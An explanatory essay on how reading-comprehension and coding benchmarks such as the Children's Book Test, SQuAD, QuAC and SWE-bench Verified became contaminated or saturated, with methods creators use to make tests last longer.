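ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the Anti-Hack score doesn't estimate what a model would have scored without the leak, because the model might have answered many of the leaked questions correctly anyway. ERNIE's score on OpenBookQA falls from 98.6% to 14.2% (71 of 500 questions). Only 73 questions were left after the researchers removed those with a detected leak, so ERNIE got 97% of the remaining questions right. Either ERNIE is good at these questions, or it had also trained on those 73 but did not recite them. The adjustment also penalizes the WinoGrande matches, which account for about a third of DeepSeek's small loss.

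The paper also describes leaks from tests that a model is not supposed to see. In Terminal-Bench, AI agents carry out computer tasks, and hidden tests check the results. One task is to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task mentions none of them. During normal work, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on 1. The agent can't see the tests as it works, but the benchmark's files are hosted online, unlike SQuAD's test questions.

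The paper gives no leak rates for the Children's Book Test, SQuAD 2.0 or QuAC because they are not among its 20 benchmarks. A similar experiment on SQuAD 2.0 would face the same problem as DROP, because SQuAD 2.0 questions also share passages. Researchers could avoid this by counting only questions about paragraphs that were not in the prompt. For the Children's Book Test, a model that continued the story correctly might have learned it from the original book, so researchers would need to test for something found only in the benchmark, such as the list of ten candidate words.

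## How long the benchmarks lasted, and what makes a test last longer

A benchmark can stop being useful in three ways. It can saturate, meaning the best models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Contamination can make its scores hard to interpret, especially if the leaked material includes the answers. Researchers may also lose interest, either because they want to measure other abilities or because the official form of the test doesn't work with new models. These things happened to the three benchmarks in different orders.

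| Benchmark | Released | First system above the human score | GPT-3 audit, May 2020 | Late use in a major model's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test | 2015 | October 2016 (common nouns) | Dropped | GPT-2, 2019 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | January 2018 (exact match), September 2018 (F1) | Not included | Olmo 3, 2025 (a version of SQuAD) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | March 2019 (both measures) | Kept | As for SQuAD 1.1 |
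| QuAC | August 2018 | None by August 2022 | Kept | Llama 3, 2024 |

### When systems reached human scores

Bajgar and colleagues trained the earliest system known to beat the human score on the Children's Book Test. They trained it on BookTest, and it beat the human score only on common nouns. Their study of its mistakes allows a rough estimate of the highest achievable score. The system got 85.7% of the common-noun development questions right, and people could answer 82% of a sample that it had missed. A very good reader might therefore reach 85.7 + 0.82 × 14.3, or about 97%. The same calculation for named entities gives about 94%. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 93.3% on common nouns and 89.1% on named entities, which left later models only four or five points to gain.

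According to Stanford University's leaderboard for SQuAD 1.1, a system from Microsoft Research Asia passed the human exact-match score of 82.3 on January 3, 2018, and one from Alibaba did the same two days later. Another Microsoft system was the first to beat the human F1 score of 91.2, on September 26.

These dates depend on whose scores count as human performance. The original SQuAD paper put human performance at 86.8 F1, which systems had passed by November 2017. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues set a higher standard by answering about 1,000 questions themselves, after practising on 500 others. They did about as well as XLNet, a model from May 2019, so the date of "human parity" on SQuAD 1.1 can move by a year and a half.

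Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* notes that SQuAD 2.0 was harder at first but did not last as long. On March 20, 2019, less than ten months after the benchmark's release, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed the human scores on both measures. Its lead in F1 was 0.022 points, equivalent to about two questions out of 8,862.

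Most of this progress followed the arrival of BERT, a pre-trained model from Google. The best system on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard in September 2018 had an F1 of 77.1. Google's BERT entry scored 83.1 that November, and the system that passed the human scores was built on BERT. Leaks are unlikely to explain the gains because the organizers kept the test questions hidden. But Google had pre-trained BERT on English Wikipedia, so its training data probably contained many of the test passages.

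No system on QuAC's leaderboard has reached the human F1 of 81.1. A copy of the benchmark's website, QuAC's *Question Answering in Context*, lists a best score of 76.3, from August 2022. That system did at least as well as people on 73.6% of the questions, but did so on every question in only 17.9% of the conversations. The best score rose by 14.3 points in the 16 months to December 2019, but by only 1.9 points in the next 32 months.

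### Whether SQuAD 2.0 saturated before the audit

A benchmark may still show which of two systems is better after models pass the human score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, therefore define saturation without reference to human performance. A benchmark is saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that any model has reached. They call it stagnated if the top models are indistinguishable for some other reason and future models may still pull ahead.

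Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅ (as fractions of 1), with the standard error of that gap:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

Here *n* is the number of test questions. An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation. The usual formula for a standard error divides by *n*, but they divide by √*n* because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise get very low indices.

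This choice matters a lot for SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC. The table shows both versions applied to the five best F1 scores on each leaderboard, assuming QuAC has about 7,000 test questions.

| Leaderboard | Gap, first to fifth | Index with √*n* | Index with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, May 2020 | 0.43 points | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| SQuAD 2.0, June 2021 | 0.24 points | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| QuAC, August 2022 | 1.7 points | 0.94 | Under 0.01 |

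Dividing by √*n* treats SQuAD 2.0's 8,862 questions as if there were only 94, which exaggerates the uncertainty. In May 2020, the top five systems were 0.43 points apart. Even with all 8,862 questions counted, the standard error of the gap was 0.39 points, so the difference was well within the usual margin of about two standard errors. Because all five systems answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might have detected smaller differences.

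The best F1 on SQuAD 2.0 then rose only from 93.0 to 93.2 by June 2021, and no later leaderboard entry beat that score. SQuAD 2.0 had therefore largely saturated for systems fine-tuned on it by the time of the GPT-3 audit, probably in part because of mistakes in the benchmark. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the passage did contain the answer to seven of 100 questions labeled unanswerable. If the test set has the same error rate, a perfect reader would lose about 3.4 points for answering such questions.

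A benchmark may still be useful for one way of testing models after it has stopped being useful for another. GPT-3's few-shot score on SQuAD 2.0 was 69.8, about 20 points below the human score, so the benchmark could still separate models that were given only a prompt.

On QuAC, the version with √*n* gives an index of 0.94 even though the best system scored almost five points below people. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation rather than saturation. The version with *n* seems more accurate, because a gap of 1.7 points on 7,000 questions is more than two standard errors. QuAC could still separate the leading systems when new entries stopped.

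The order of events therefore differed for each benchmark. OpenAI dropped the Children's Book Test because of contamination, when scores had only a little room left to improve, and most researchers then lost interest in it. For SQuAD 2.0, passage overlap probably came first, with BERT in 2018. The benchmark was saturated by 2020, and in 2023 ChatGPT's ability to recite examples showed that questions and answers had leaked too. QuAC had passage overlap but never saturated, and submissions to its leaderboard tapered off before any system matched human performance.

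### Whether years of reuse inflated SQuAD scores

Researchers had tested on SQuAD for years by 2020, and they naturally kept the changes that raised their scores. This can produce adaptive overfitting, in which systems become tuned to the peculiarities of one test set without any leak. Miller and colleagues looked for it by writing new tests. The difference between a system's old and new scores has three parts:

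old score − new score = effect of reuse + effect of different material + chance

To isolate the first part, they made one new test as close to the original as they could. They drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, excluding any in SQuAD's training or development sets, and used the text from around June 2016. They matched paragraph lengths to SQuAD's and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, website design and time per task, and the original pay adjusted for inflation. They made three more tests the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

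SQuAD's organizers required researchers to submit working code, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of the original systems unchanged. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the new test for each point gained on the old one.

| Source of new test | Questions | Average difference in F1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 1.02 |
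| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues found that systems' scores on the new Wikipedia test rose in a nearly straight line with their scores on the old test. If reuse had inflated the old scores, later systems' scores on the new test should have levelled off while their old scores kept rising. Scores on SQuAD's development set also closely matched those on the hidden test set for all but three systems, although anyone could download the development questions with their answers. The line's slope was 0.92, so a system 20 points ahead on the old test would be only about 18 ahead on the new one. A small effect from reuse could explain the smaller lead, but so could slight differences in the new questions.

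This is good evidence that most of the progress on SQuAD 1.1 was real, but it cannot rule out that systems benefited from having seen the test passages in pre-training. Systems pre-trained on Wikipedia had probably trained on the articles in both the new test and the old one, so any benefit would have raised both scores.

The *New York Times* test gives a better idea of that benefit. Systems scored 3.8 points lower on it, while people scored only 0.1 lower, so the articles were barely harder to read. But the slope of 1.02 means weak and strong systems lost about the same amount. The weaker ones included BiDAF, from 2016, before pre-training on Wikipedia was common. If the drop came from losing familiar passages, the later, pre-trained systems should have lost more. Some of their training data may also have included newspaper articles, which would hide part of the effect.

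Systems lost much more on Reddit and Amazon, an average of 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively, while people lost about three points on each. The benchmark is also limited, then, because a high score on encyclopedia articles is a poor guide to how well a system reads informal writing.

### Private and public tests

If leaked answers are the main cause of saturation, hiding a test set should slow it. Akhtar and colleagues examined this with 60 text benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, and rated 29 highly or very highly saturated. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between the 56 benchmarks they classed as public and the four they classed as private.

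Four hidden benchmarks are far too few to show whether hiding a test's answers makes it less likely to saturate. If hiding them halved the chance from 50% to 25%, the expected number of saturated tests among the four would fall only from two to one. The classification is also doubtful. SQuAD 2.0, QuAC, DROP, GLUE and SuperGLUE are all in the study and all have hidden test answers, so at least one of them must count as public. This may be reasonable, because most researchers now use the public development sets of these tests, but it means the comparison is not simply between hidden and published answers.

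The study's other results are also less certain than they look. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is not statistically significant on its own, although age and size were the most consistent predictors when they analysed all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated. A larger *n* lowers the standard error, and therefore the index, even if the models' scores stay the same.

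Saturation and contamination are separate problems. SQuAD 2.0's hidden test set made scores more trustworthy, but the benchmark still saturated quickly because systems improved.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly all these problems can now arise together. OpenAI published this set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects in August 2024. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced on February 23, 2026, 18 months later, that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months.

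OpenAI first checked 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they judged 59.4% of them, or about 82, to have serious flaws. Some tests required a function name that did not appear in the problem, while others checked for features that the model had no reason to add. If no honest solution could pass the tests for those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, less than three points above the best score.

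The second reason was leakage. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem did not, and correctly identified the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score improved over six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses, so the 6.2 points do not measure the effect of the leak.

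SWE-bench Verified resembles the Children's Book Test more than it does SQuAD. A public code project contains the bug and its fix, just as a book contains the passage and the missing word. A model can therefore learn the answers from the original source, even if nobody uploads the benchmark. SQuAD differs because its source, Wikipedia, contains the answers but not the questions.

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks, which is possible because some tests accepted incomplete solutions. Replacing a leaked test is therefore of limited use unless someone checks the new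 one carefully.

A benchmark can stay in use after one company retires it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed" but still describes how Epoch runs it, using 484 of the 500 problems.

### What SQuAD and QuAC can still measure

Older reading tests have also stayed in use. Stanford's HELM project, which began in 2022 and tests many language models under the same conditions, included QuAC two years after the GPT-3 audit. EvalEval's *Benchmark Saturation*, the code that accompanies the study by Akhtar and colleagues, still lists QuAC among the eight HELM tests it analyses.

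QuAC scores are hard to interpret for models that haven't been fine-tuned on it. The *QuAC* page of the website LLM Reference gives an F1 of 42.9 for a 34-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. GPT-3 scored 41.5 in 2020. Neither model was given examples. Fine-tuned systems score over 30 points higher, partly because they learn how QuAC's workers chose their long answer spans. A model that answers correctly in its own words can lose most of the credit, so a low F1 may be due as much to the style of the answers as to poor reading.

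SQuAD remains useful mainly to developers who compare versions of their own model. The Olmo 3 team used it in 2025 to help decide whether to include a new batch of training data. Such trials often involve small or partly trained models, whose scores still have plenty of room to rise. If both versions have trained on the same Wikipedia articles, passage overlap should affect their scores about equally, so the difference between the scores can still be informative.

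However, the data in that trial were questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. A higher SQuAD score after such training shows that the model has become better at answering questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence that the model would read a contract or a medical report better, and finding out would require a test on another kind of text.

### Ways to make a test last longer

Benchmark creators have tried several ways to protect their tests. They work against different kinds of contamination, and most work only for a time.

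| Method | Passage overlap | Question-and-answer leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Masked names | Makes it less useful | Makes it less useful if the masks change |
| Hidden test set | No protection | Prevents it while the questions stay secret |
| Text newer than the training data | Prevents it for existing models | Prevents it for existing models |
| Invented documents | Prevents it until publication | Prevents it until publication |
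| Encrypted files and marker strings | No protection if the passages are already public | Reduces accidental leaks |
| Regularly renewed questions | No protection unless the passages also change | Makes old leaks harmless |

**Masked names.** The CNN/Daily Mail dataset of 2015 takes its passages from news articles and makes each question by deleting one name from a summary of the article. Its creators replaced every name with an anonymous label and shuffled the labels each time a model trained on the data. Remembering a politician's name therefore helps a model little, because the right answer might be "entity 7" in one version and "entity 23" in another.

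Hill and colleagues chose not to mask names in the Children's Book Test. Masking them would have helped only with the questions about names, because the book would still have contained the missing nouns, verbs and prepositions. A model that recognized the rest of the story could also have worked out the masked names. Masking also makes some questions worse, and Bajgar and colleagues cite an estimate that it may have left about 17% of the CNN/Daily Mail questions unanswerable even for people.

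Hiding the test sets of SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC protected their answers, because web crawlers cannot collect unpublished questions. Crawlers could still collect the Wikipedia passages. Hiding a test set also works only if developers are willing and able to submit their models, and OpenAI often could not submit GPT-3.

In principle, a hidden test can also leak through its scores, because researchers can learn a little from each result about which changes suit those particular questions. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that this did little damage on SQuAD, even after years of submissions.

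If a passage appeared after a model's developers had collected their corpus, the model can't have trained on it or on questions about it. This protection ends with the next model whose corpus includes the passage. It also depends on an accurate cutoff date, which many developers don't publish, and on the passage really being new. A news story may repeat paragraphs from older ones, and a new encyclopedia article may be a translation or describe events already covered in the training data.

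New text also makes comparisons difficult. Systems lost 14 points on average when Miller and colleagues tested them on text from Reddit instead of Wikipedia, and contamination was not the obvious reason. If a model does worse on this month's articles than on SQuAD, the cause may be the style or subject of the new articles rather than contamination. A fair comparison needs old and new passages of the same kind, with questions written in the same way.

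RepLiQA, a benchmark from 2024, uses documents that people wrote about imaginary events, people and places, and its questions cover details found only in those documents. This prevents passage overlap. It also stops a model from answering from general knowledge, as it might with new articles about real people, because a detail such as who designed the waterworks in an invented town appears only in the document.

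The protection lasts only while the documents are unpublished, which is why RepLiQA's five sets came out in stages. Writing new documents also costs much more than copying them from Wikipedia. Because the documents describe an imaginary world, readers can't use knowledge they would normally rely on, so the test measures something narrower than everyday reading.

**Encrypted files and canary strings.** OpenAI advises benchmark creators to put a password on files they publish. A crawler that downloads one gets only scrambled text, while a researcher with the password can still open the file. Creators can also add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to every file so that developers can remove any document that contains it from their training data. If a model can produce the code without being shown it, its training data almost certainly included a marked file or another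 page that quoted the code.

Both methods depend on other people being careful. A single user can post an unlocked copy, and a blog that quotes ten questions will probably leave out the code. The code also works only if developers look for it. Neither method would have kept SQuAD's passages out of GPT-3's training data, because Wikipedia's own pages have no password or code. They would have helped somewhat to protect the development questions, which have been online in plain text since 2016.

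**Regularly renewed questions.** Creators can also assume that questions will leak, and replace them regularly. This need not be expensive for a test like SQuAD. At the original rate of $9 an hour and four minutes per paragraph, each paragraph costs 60 cents. A new set the size of Miller and colleagues' Wikipedia test would need at least 1,600 paragraphs, or about $1,000 of work in 2016 prices, not counting the extra answers and checking. New questions about the same articles would deal with leaked answers, but the passages would still be in the models' training data.

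Replacing a test's questions does not keep it difficult, either. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 in Akhtar and colleagues' study. Its top five models all score about 79%, within 1.09 points of one another. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation because better models might still score further apart. Frequent changes also make it harder to compare new models with old ones unless someone reruns the old ones on the new questions. SQuAD's organizers could do this because they had the submitted code, but a company may withdraw an online model before the next questions are ready.
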